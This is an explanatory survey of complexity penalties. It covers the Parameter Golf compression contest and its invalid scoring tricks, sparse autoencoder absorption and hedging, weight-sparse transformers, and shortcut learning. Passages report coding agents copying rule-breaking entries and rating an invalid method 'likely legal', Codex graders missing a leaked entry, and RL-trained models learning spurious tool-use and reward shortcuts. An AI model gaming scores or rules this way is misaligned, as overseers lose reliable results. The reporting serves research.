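Participants used better compression to fit larger networks within the size limit. The starting model stored weights at 8 bits each. Moving to 6 bits freed roughly 4 MB, which made room for two more layers (11 instead of 9) and wider ones. Most strong entries also used GPTQ, a method that rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. Better file compression saved more space. On average, entries with one-bit or three-valued weights scored worse than those without, though Paudel and Sheshappanavar stress that such comparisons are only correlations.

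Other gains moved complexity into computation, which had its own limit. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a participant's history of the contest, describes how later record-setting models ran layers 3 to 5 three times in a row, which gave them 17 processing steps with only 11 stored layers. This slowed each training step, so participants switched the loop on only after 35% of the training time. The time limit was an imperfect measure of computation. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes renting machines with the same type of chip in several countries. One took 91 milliseconds per training step and another took 216, so the faster one could process 2.4 times as much text in ten minutes.

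Some of the improvement came from changing only the evaluation. The original script cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so a token had only about 512 earlier tokens of context on average. A sliding window that advances 64 tokens at a time gives each scored token at least 960. This lowered the score by 0.032 but required 16 times as many runs of the network.

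Test-time training goes further and changes the model during evaluation. In the permitted form, the software scores a piece of a document, takes a training step on that piece, and then scores the next one. The training changes small added matrices, which the software resets at the end of the document. Some later record entries also updated the main weights, using documents that had already been scored. In romeerp's entry, *Record* (2026), this lowered the score from 1.0812 to 1.0678, an improvement slightly larger than the loss from rounding the weights.

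The sliding window and test-time training together account for roughly a quarter of the total fall, about 0.045 of 0.166. This is an estimate, because the two figures come from different models and the effects of techniques don't simply add up. The rest came from changes to storage, architecture, training and tokenisers. Participants usually combined these changes, so nobody can cleanly separate the share due to compression.

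### When a score is a code length

The contest began without complete rules on evaluation. The participant's history lists four conditions that emerged from public discussion while it was under way:

- The probability of a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
- The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one.
- A model may train on a piece of text only after scoring it.
- Each token counts once, at its first scoring.

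These conditions make the score a real code length, because a receiver with the 16 MB file could decode the text token by token. Permitted test-time training is a prequential code, so the added matrices take up no space in the file.

Several spectacular scores came from methods that no receiver could have decoded, or from faulty arithmetic:

| Method | Reported score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes with a table of phrase counts | 0.118 | 1.160 for the network alone |
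| Re-scoring after each round of adaptation | 0.819 | 1.126 before adaptation |
| Tuning on the tokens about to be scored | 0.741 | 1.178 when tuned only on earlier tokens |
| Dividing by the wrong number of bytes | 0.980 | 1.067 with the right number |

The first entry, by aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record*, used an n-gram table, which counts how often each token followed each short sequence of tokens. The software built the table as it went through the text, then returned to the early parts and scored them again with the fuller table. A score of 0.118 would compress the 151 MB of text to 2.2 MB. An organiser closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the table had already counted in the first. The second entry, by minh-stakc (2026), in *Record*, trained its model on each document several times and kept only the scores from the last round. The same organiser called this "equivalent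 to training on test".

Maio's entry left the network unchanged and adjusted 1,536 additional numbers for every 96 tokens, using the same tokens it was about to score. Those numbers existed only during evaluation, so they took up none of the 16 MB. A receiver would have needed them in advance, and sending them at even one bit each would take 16 bits per token, more than the 13 bits needed to specify a token from a vocabulary of 8,192. The organisers had not ruled on the method when Maio wrote, but another participant had shown that it violated the first condition. Maio describes the corrected version as a small improvement, although its score of 1.1775 is worse than the 1.1602 given for the same baseline without tuning.

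Probabilities that sum to more than one have a similar effect. Some entries mixed a network's predictions with those of PPM-D, a classical byte-by-byte compression method. They gave each byte of an n-byte token the probability p^(1/n), where p was the token's probability. Suppose four two-byte tokens start with different letters and have a probability of 0.25 each. Each first letter then gets √0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 2, which violates Kraft's inequality. The reported scores for such entries were between 0.8 and 1.0. According to the participant's history, the gain over the network alone disappears when the probabilities are correct.

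Invalid scores also complicate the statistics. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the apparent benefit of most techniques shrank to around zero among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. The clearest exception, with an average advantage of 0.080, was n-gram backoff, which uses shorter sequences when a longer one is new. But most of these scores are self-reported, and the analysis excluded only those below 0.9. That cutoff did not exclude an n-gram entry by Maio at 0.964, which the organisers' ban on such caches later put in doubt. In the contest's last phase, when leading entries adopted n-gram methods, the verified record fell by less than 0.01 in total. The best final entry still included a corrected n-gram component, so the idea has some value, but probably far less than 0.080.

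### Storing the answers in the file

Spokane Way's *Paid Prefix + Train-Only 7L 384d* (2026) met the size limit with part of the validation text stored in the file. It used 8.75 MB for the first 12.9 million validation tokens, about 21% of the total, and 7.12 MB for a small network that predicted the rest. It averaged 1.024 when the record was 1.1748. Spokane Way described the method openly and argued that the rules limited the number of bytes, not what they contained.

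An organiser disagreed in the discussion of spokane-way (2026), *SOTA Attempt*, arguing that the contest was meant to measure prediction of unseen text and that storing the validation text amounted to training on it. The four conditions would not have excluded the method, because a receiver with the file could decode everything. The problem is that the participant chose the file's contents after seeing the text, which also invalidates an Occam bound. The organiser offered to keep the entry outside the record table as an example of what not to do.

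Storing text in the file helped only because bytes below the limit carried no penalty. A two-part code, which counts the file and the message together, would have removed this incentive. The small network needed about 1.29 bits per byte on the text it had to predict. If the stored text was about as predictable, encoding it with the network would have taken 5.1 MB, compared with 8.75 MB in the file. The total would then have been about 31.5 MB instead of about 35.2 MB.

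### Tokenisers

The starting tokeniser had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and later entries used 8,192. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the model makes fewer predictions for the same text, but each prediction is harder and the vocabulary takes up more space in the file. Many tokens in such a vocabulary differ only in capitalisation, like "the", "The" and "THE". mikeapedia (2026) puts the share of these duplicates at 21.1% and describes a tokeniser that removed them by converting all text to lower case.

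The organisers ruled this out because it discards information. A model given only lower-case text does not have to predict which letters were capitals, but that information is needed to recover the original. They accepted romeerp's alternative, CaseOps, which also uses lower-case words but inserts special tokens to mark capitals, so the original can be recovered exactly. The score includes the bits needed to predict these tokens and still divides the total by the number of bytes in the original text.

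One participant's software mistakenly included the special marks in the byte count. It divided by 164.6 million bytes instead of 151.1 million, which lowered the score from 1.067 to 0.980. The participant published a correction after another contestant pointed out the mistake.

### How invalid methods spread

Coding agents made it easy to build on any public entry, including invalid ones. OpenAI reports that when entries outside the rules had unusually good scores, other agents sometimes copied them and took the same approach further. In notes from one participant's agent session, which the code history links to aamodbhatt's entry, the two-pass method was marked "likely legal" and n-gram work was ranked ahead of improving the network. The organiser closed the entry soon afterwards. According to notes in another participant's code, written with an AI model, the organisers had closed all the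 n-gram entries it was targeting, so work should switch to accepted ones.

Copying also spread an error in a script for preparing CaseOps data. The script started the training set at document 10,000, although the validation set covered documents 0 to 49,999, so the training data included 80% of the validation documents. On the last day, entries with this flaw reached 1.043, while the best clean score was 1.0576. Most of the people who submitted these entries had inherited the script without knowing about the flaw.

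OpenAI sometimes received hundreds of submissions in a day, too many for people to inspect by hand, so it built a bot on its coding agent, Codex, to flag suspicious ones for human review. For the final audit, cocohearts used several Codex graders in parallel to scan 192 late submissions. The graders missed an entry trained on the leaked documents, which stayed on the draft leaderboard until a participant noticed that its log listed 1,499 training files, but the clean dataset had 80.

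## Sparsity penalties meant to make models understandable

Researchers also use complexity penalties to look for parts of a network that people can understand. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept by a direction in its activation space, and that these directions can overlap slightly, so the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call these directions features. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activations for the word "Canada" might be the sum of features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

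### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network for splitting activations into features. Its input x is the list of activations at one point in the language model for one token, which is 768 numbers in a small version of GPT-2. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x, often with tens of thousands of entries. Each entry is the activation of one unit, and each unit has its own decoder vector, a column of W_dec. Apart from the constant b_dec, the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation. The decoder vectors together form a dictionary. Training minimises

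|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is an L1 penalty, applied here to the activations instead of the weights, and it makes most activations zero.

Many newer designs fix the number of active units instead of using such a penalty. A BatchTopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps only the largest activations in a batch of tokens, so an average of k units are active per token. In either design, L0 means the average number of active units per token.

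Researchers hope that if a few units are enough to describe each token, each unit will stand for one recognisable concept. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains that they use sparsity as a proxy because people are slow to rate how understandable units are, and their ratings provide no gradient for training.

### Smaller activations, longer vectors

The L1 penalty here covers only the activations, so the simplest way to lower it without making them sparser is to halve every activation and double every decoder vector. This halves the penalty but doesn't change the reconstruction or the number of active units. Repeating it brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. An L2 penalty on a ReLU unit's weights limits this kind of rescaling because it covers both the incoming and the outgoing weights.

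The usual remedy is to keep every decoder vector at length 1. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), the software removes the part of the gradient that would change a vector's length and rescales the vector to length 1 after each training step. An alternative is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so that lengthening the vector and shrinking the activation to match no longer lowers the penalty.

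Even with the length fixed, L1 shrinks the activations that stay nonzero, just as it shrinks weights. In an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) with λ = 1, the autoencoder reconstructs a feature at half its true strength. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that gating or thresholding the activations can reduce this shrinkage, but recovering the true concepts is a separate problem.

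### Feature absorption

Whenever the token is "short", the features "short" and "starts with S" are both present. Suppose the two features are at right angles, each has length 1, and the autoencoder has a unit for each. The faithful code for "short" activates both units at strength 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2.

A code that merges the two features has a lower sparsity penalty. The "short" unit's decoder vector can point in the direction of the two features' sum. That sum has length √2, so the unit alone can reconstruct "short" with an activation of about 1.41. The "starts with S" unit must then be inactive on "short", which its encoder can achieve by subtracting the strength of the "short" feature from that of "starts with S".

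| Token | Faithful code | L1 cost | Merged code | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | both units at 1 | 2 | "short" unit at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct both tokens perfectly, so even a tiny λ favours the merged one. Methods that limit the number of active units also favour it, because it uses one unit where the faithful code uses two. The resulting unit seems to mean "starts with S" but has unexplained exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

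They also prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. If δ is the share of "starts with S" that the "short" unit has taken over, the L1 cost of "short" in their proof is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. But the proof lets the merged decoder vector grow to a length of √2, so part of this saving comes from the scaling trick. With all decoder vectors kept at length 1, the cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

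which also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, where it reaches 1.41. Gradient descent can therefore move from the faithful code to full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

In a simulation with four features and four units, the autoencoder recovered every feature when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared between those two but did not affect the others. If the strength of the more general feature varied, its unit was sometimes weakly active where it should have been strongly active, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. This also appeared when the more specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

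### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in practice using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. They chose a task with clear answers, identifying the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations, and compared it with the closest autoencoder unit. In every autoencoder, these units identified first letters less well on average than the probes did.

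One unit in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a unit for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" unit's decoder vector pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main unit's, but the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of the feature.

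Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the language model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" unit. Setting this unit to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other unit to zero. After they removed the component from the unit, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and ones they trained on two other language models. It was more common in autoencoders with more units and in those with fewer units active at a time. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only tokens on which the main unit is completely inactive and a single other unit clearly dominates. Their method also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

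Absorption matters most when nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. For example, a unit that seems to detect deception might be inactive for some kinds of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not show this.

One of the autoencoders had separate units for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L". Chanin and colleagues regard this kind of feature splitting as less of a problem, because both units are easy to identify and together they cover the whole concept.

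### Feature hedging

Units can also mix features when there is no sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace this to the reconstruction loss. If an autoencoder has fewer units than features, mixing a little of a missing feature into a unit can give a lower average error than having that unit represent a single feature exactly.

One of their examples has a single unit and two features, one general and one specific, at right angles and each of length 1. The general feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the specific one in another 10%. The encoder and decoder use the same vector. If that vector matches the general feature exactly, the average squared error is 0.10, because the unit misses the specific feature in one input out of ten. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the vector tilts 17 degrees towards the specific feature, so the unit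 then represents a mixture of the two.

Features that seldom occur together cause the reverse problem, where a unit for one feature includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging in some simulations with positively correlated features, but not when one feature implied the other or when the two seldom occurred together.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | reconstruction loss |
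| Relation between the features | one (nearly) always implies the other | any correlation |
| Effect of adding units | worse | better |
| Typical result | a unit with exceptions | a unit with traces of other features |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 units to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones. They compared this with a copy trained for the same length of time without the extra units. Hedging was far worse in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tested. Making an autoencoder smaller to reduce absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

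### Too few or too many active units

Hedging can also occur when there are enough units but too few are allowed to be active at once. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, plotting reconstruction error against it and preferring the method with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this comparison can lead researchers to reject a correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with 50 units and an L0 of 11 (11 units active on average) recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every unit mixed several features. This trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct dictionary and the same L0. Mixing lowers the error because mixed units can partly reconstruct features that the correct dictionary has to leave out at that L0. They also prove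 that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed units, but at an L0 of 18 many units were still correct. Further training also corrected the effects of too high an L0 more easily than those of too low an L0. An autoencoder that began with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 ended with the correct features, while one that began at 2 still had many wrong features at the end.

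Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using high similarity between an autoencoder's decoder vectors as a warning sign that its L0 is wrong. Units that mix the same features have more similar decoder vectors, and in the simulations the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few units also did best at an L0 near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this evidence.

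The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and some units may need a higher L0 than others. The first-letter experiments in *A is for Absorption* gave much lower values, 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, but they used different autoencoders and a single kind of task. The simulations are stronger evidence because their correct features are known, but they assume that activations are sums of separate features.

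### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are the most thoroughly tested remedy for absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained one with 65,536 units on Gemma-2-2B. Its loss summed the errors of five reconstructions, which used only the first 2,048 units, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.

If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 units and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary has no "short" unit to supply the missing feature when the "starts with S" unit is inactive on "short". The reconstruction error then rises, which offsets the lower sparsity penalty from absorption. The early units therefore tend to hold general features, and the later ones add detail.

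With 40 active units per token, the nested autoencoder compared with an ordinary BatchTopK one as follows:

| | Nested | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Units needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Nesting also increased training time by about 50%, but it let Bussmann and colleagues remove single concepts with less effect on others. A language model rated the units in both designs about equally easy for people to interpret, so the evidence that nesting improves understanding comes mainly from the absorption and concept-removal tests. Bussmann and colleagues caution that such automatic measures may miss what matters to people who use the units.

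The innermost dictionary is a narrow autoencoder, so nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption makes a general unit less active when a specific feature is present, and hedging makes it more active, so the two can partly cancel out. No single weighting removes both problems for every feature. In tests with five nested dictionaries, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several measures. The innermost dictionary then had about a third of the full dictionary's weight.

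Nesting does not make the dictionary stable either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that separate training runs, or runs with different sparsity levels, may not find the same useful features.

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose replacing sparsity with description length. They imagine sending a language model's activations to someone who has the decoder. For each active unit, the sender states which unit it is and how active it is. With D units in the dictionary and B bits of precision, this takes at most about

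L0 × (B + log2 D) bits per token

A lower L0 (fewer active units) usually requires a larger dictionary for the same accuracy, and each active unit in a larger dictionary takes more bits to identify. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active units out of 25,000 and 7 bits of precision, sending the identities and values of the active units takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

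At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one unit is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. They multiplied by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest message, but it is the only one of the three that loses information, explaining 93% of the variance. None of these figures includes the bits needed to describe the decoder, which would be astronomically large for the dictionary of whole texts.

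They tested the idea on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had units that resembled pen strokes, which can be combined into many digits. Sparser autoencoders had units that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had units that looked like small fragments. The result is encouraging, but the dataset is simple, and strokes were judged the more meaningful parts by visual inspection.

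Description length also helps to decide when to add a third unit for the combination of two features. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of inputs. Adding the third unit always lowers L0, because one unit replaces two whenever both features are present. But if the features are independent, stating which units are active takes 0.954 bits per input with the extra unit and 0.938 without it, so leaving it out gives the shorter description. If the two features occur together in 8% of inputs, the extra unit reduces the total to 0.685 bits and is worth adding.

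Absorption is a harder case. Suppose that a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The number of bits needed to state which units are active depends on the code:

| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful units, each encoded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Absorption, each unit encoded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Faithful units, the specific one encoded only if the general one is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |

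When units are encoded separately, minimising description length favours absorption, just as sparsity does. The faithful units give a shorter description only if the code uses the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend such a code, using birds and animals as their example, and show that it is always shorter than separate encoding with absorption. But it requires building the hierarchy into the autoencoder or finding it during training.

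The method also takes a lot of computation, since it trains many autoencoders and then picks one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes that error. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the description length to the training loss, which would avoid the search over many models.

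### Language models with mostly zero weights

An autoencoder describes a model's activations but does not simplify the computation between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained language models with very few connections. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept as training went on. This limits L0 directly, so there is no λ to choose.

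The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average value and counted the remaining connections. At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

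The method itself causes part of that difference. A connection is a non-zero weight, and the search removes neurons and channels but not individual connections, so a dense model keeps every connection between the parts that remain. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is. They studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention layer then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

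A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than a small number of connections. But Gao and colleagues chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. The neurons and channels in the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

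Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Among models of the same total size, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, the larger network has a longer description length, because it takes more bits to specify the position of each non-zero weight. This takes about 8 bits per non-zero weight when 1 weight in 100 is non-zero, and about 11 when 1 in 1,000 is.

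Gao and colleagues have not scaled their models past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they consider it infeasible to train leading models this way. They are also trying to explain existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

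A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether people can explain single weights. It covers one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed its two checks for interpretability, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all weights in the sparse models can be explained, but that figure includes the zeros, which need no explanation and make up 99.9% of the weights in the sparsest models.

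## When the simplest rule that fits is not the intended one

Even an accurate complexity measure can select a simple model that has learned the wrong rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Water birds usually appear in front of water. If they always do in the training photographs, and land birds never do, a rule based only on the background gives the same answers on those photographs as one based on the bird.

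Both rules then encode the training labels equally well, so in a two-part code only the lengths of the rules differ, and any λ above zero selects the shorter rule. More photographs of the same kind don't change this. The Occam bound still holds, because the background rule is accurate on new examples from the same source. But the rule fails on a duck standing in a field. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

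If the shortcut sometimes makes mistakes, enough data can reverse the choice. Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 bits more to describe:

| Shortcut is right on | Extra bits per label | Examples needed before the intended rule has the shorter total |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of examples | 0.286 | about 3,500 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 12,400 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

These figures assume λ = 1. A stronger penalty multiplies the numbers in the last column by λ, so doubling λ has the same effect on the choice as halving the data.

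### Networks that ignored half the picture

Ordinary training can favour shortcuts even without a complexity penalty. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by joining a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and those in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified the test images perfectly.

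They then replaced one half of each test picture at a time with the same half of a picture chosen at random. Replacing the photographs had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. When they replaced the digits, the networks did no better than guessing. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

The digits were slightly more reliable than the photographs, so relying on them was reasonable. To remove this advantage, Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which every cue was a number that predicted the label perfectly. A single cut point separated the classes on the easy cue, while on the harder ones the classes alternated in five or seven bands. Networks used only the easy cue, even when the data also contained 249 harder ones. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a simplified version of the task, gradient descent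 leads a network with one hidden layer to the same result.

In another experiment, the easy cue carried no information for 10% of the examples. A network that used only that cue could be right at most 95% of the time, while any one of the seven-band cues was enough to classify every example correctly. The networks still relied on the easy cue and got about 5% of new examples wrong. When Shah and colleagues removed that cue, networks of the same kind reached 100% accuracy.

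The usual remedies didn't help. An L2 penalty and dropout did not remove the preference when all the cues were reliable, and a search over weight decay and three other training settings did not remove the 5% error. Ensembles and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, did not make networks use the harder cues.

An accurate description-length penalty would not have changed the choice between equally reliable cues, because it also favours the easy one. It should have helped when the easy cue was unreliable. That cue leaves one bit of uncertainty on one label in ten, or 1,000 bits over 10,000 examples, whereas a rule with seven bands needs only a few more cut points, at perhaps 10 bits each. The networks' training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative examples, which takes far more bits than a few cut points. Their error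 therefore came from failing to find a short description, as with the parity transformer, rather than from preferring one.

All of this evidence comes from constructed data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers use such data because they lack a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

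### When more data changes the rule

Marty and colleagues tested whether description length predicts which cue a network will use. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, and the intended cue was the digit's shape. In one version, colour was an easier but usually less reliable cue. In another, a small pattern at the edge of the image was more reliable than the shape, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use it.

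As the training set grew, networks moved from colour to shape in the first version, and from shape to the edge patterns in the second. Marty and colleagues predicted the training set size at which each switch would happen. They estimated the length of each rule from its prequential regret, using data in which only that rule's cue predicted the label, and then calculated the size at which one rule's total fell below the other's. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

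The agreement follows partly from how the estimate is defined. A rule that this kind of network learns from few examples has low regret, so the estimate counts it as short. The network's early adoption of that rule is therefore unsurprising. The calculation also assumes a sudden switch between rules that use separate cues, whereas the real networks changed gradually.

Still, the experiment shows that a preference for short descriptions can work for or against the intended rule. A stronger penalty delays the switch to the intended rule when the shortcut is simpler, but keeps the model on the intended rule for longer when the shortcut is more complex. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can also protect a model from a more complex shortcut. A designer who doesn't know which kind of shortcut the data contain can't tell whether to raise or lower λ.

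### Tasks that need a less simple function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the simplicity bias of neural networks. Earlier work had traced much of this bias to the ReLU activation function, so they used an algorithm to design a replacement for each dataset. Each replacement was a chain of about 50 straight segments that could together form any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop altered the function to improve performance on held-back data. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

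For image classification, the new functions were hardly better than ReLUs, and those that started out as ReLUs ended up resembling a smooth variant already in wide use. The gains were larger elsewhere:

- **Predicting numbers.** When networks had to output the class of an image as a number, the new functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more complex networks were the more accurate ones.
- **Tables.** On 16 datasets of ordinary tabular data, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied from dataset to dataset.
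- **Arithmetic.** On addition modulo 27, where the sum starts again from 0 after 26, networks learned about ten times faster. A single function designed for 22 such tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs.

The arithmetic result is consistent with favouring short descriptions. Addition modulo 27 takes one line of code, but its output repeatedly drops from 26 to 0, so it is complex by Teney and colleagues' measure. In effect, a ReLU network has a description language in which this function needs a long description.

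Teney and colleagues also returned to pictures that combine digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digits, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph indicated the class. With an activation function designed to favour photographs, the network relied on them much more early in training, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. To design the function, they needed held-back images in which the photograph indicated the class and the digit did not, which provided information about the intended rule that was missing from the training set.

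All these networks were small and fully connected, so the results may not carry over to larger designs. Image tasks may also differ from one another, a possibility that *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) explores.

### Shortcuts in language models

Even large pretrained models can learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to use web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, adding an irrelevant cue to one group in each run. When every factual question had the cue, the model could learn to search either when a question needed facts or when the cue appeared.

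One cue was a line imitating an entry in a web index. After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems that carried this line, and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was similar with the line (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), so a test of the final answers would probably have missed this behaviour. With a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

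They also varied the percentage of training examples with the formatting cue that were factual questions. The shortcut was clear when this was at least 80% and almost vanished at 70%. This threshold comes from a single cue and one training run per setting.

Cues that resembled program code had much less effect. They did not produce a comparable rise in needless use of Python when attached to maths problems, and they raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points when attached to factual questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well, and that it is stronger when the cue and the tool are related in meaning. The model had improved at factual questions but not at maths, which fits the first suggestion without ruling out other causes. The second suggestion would also fit a description-length account, because a pretrained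 model already links web indexes with searching, so a rule that connects the two should take few additional bits.

Their remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. This reduced the difference between problems with and without the cue to 0.3 percentage points or less, without lowering overall accuracy on the maths tests. The penalty depends on whether a tool call is judged necessary, not on complexity, so it works by giving the model information about what the designers want.

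Recent work has found related problems in written reasoning and factual recall. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on arithmetic modulo 38 with written steps skipped steps more often when a number in the problem was 0, 2 or 19, values that correlate directly with the answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can lead models to recall memorised answers instead of reasoning. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that chance associations in training text lead to confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss and that persist in larger models.

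### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

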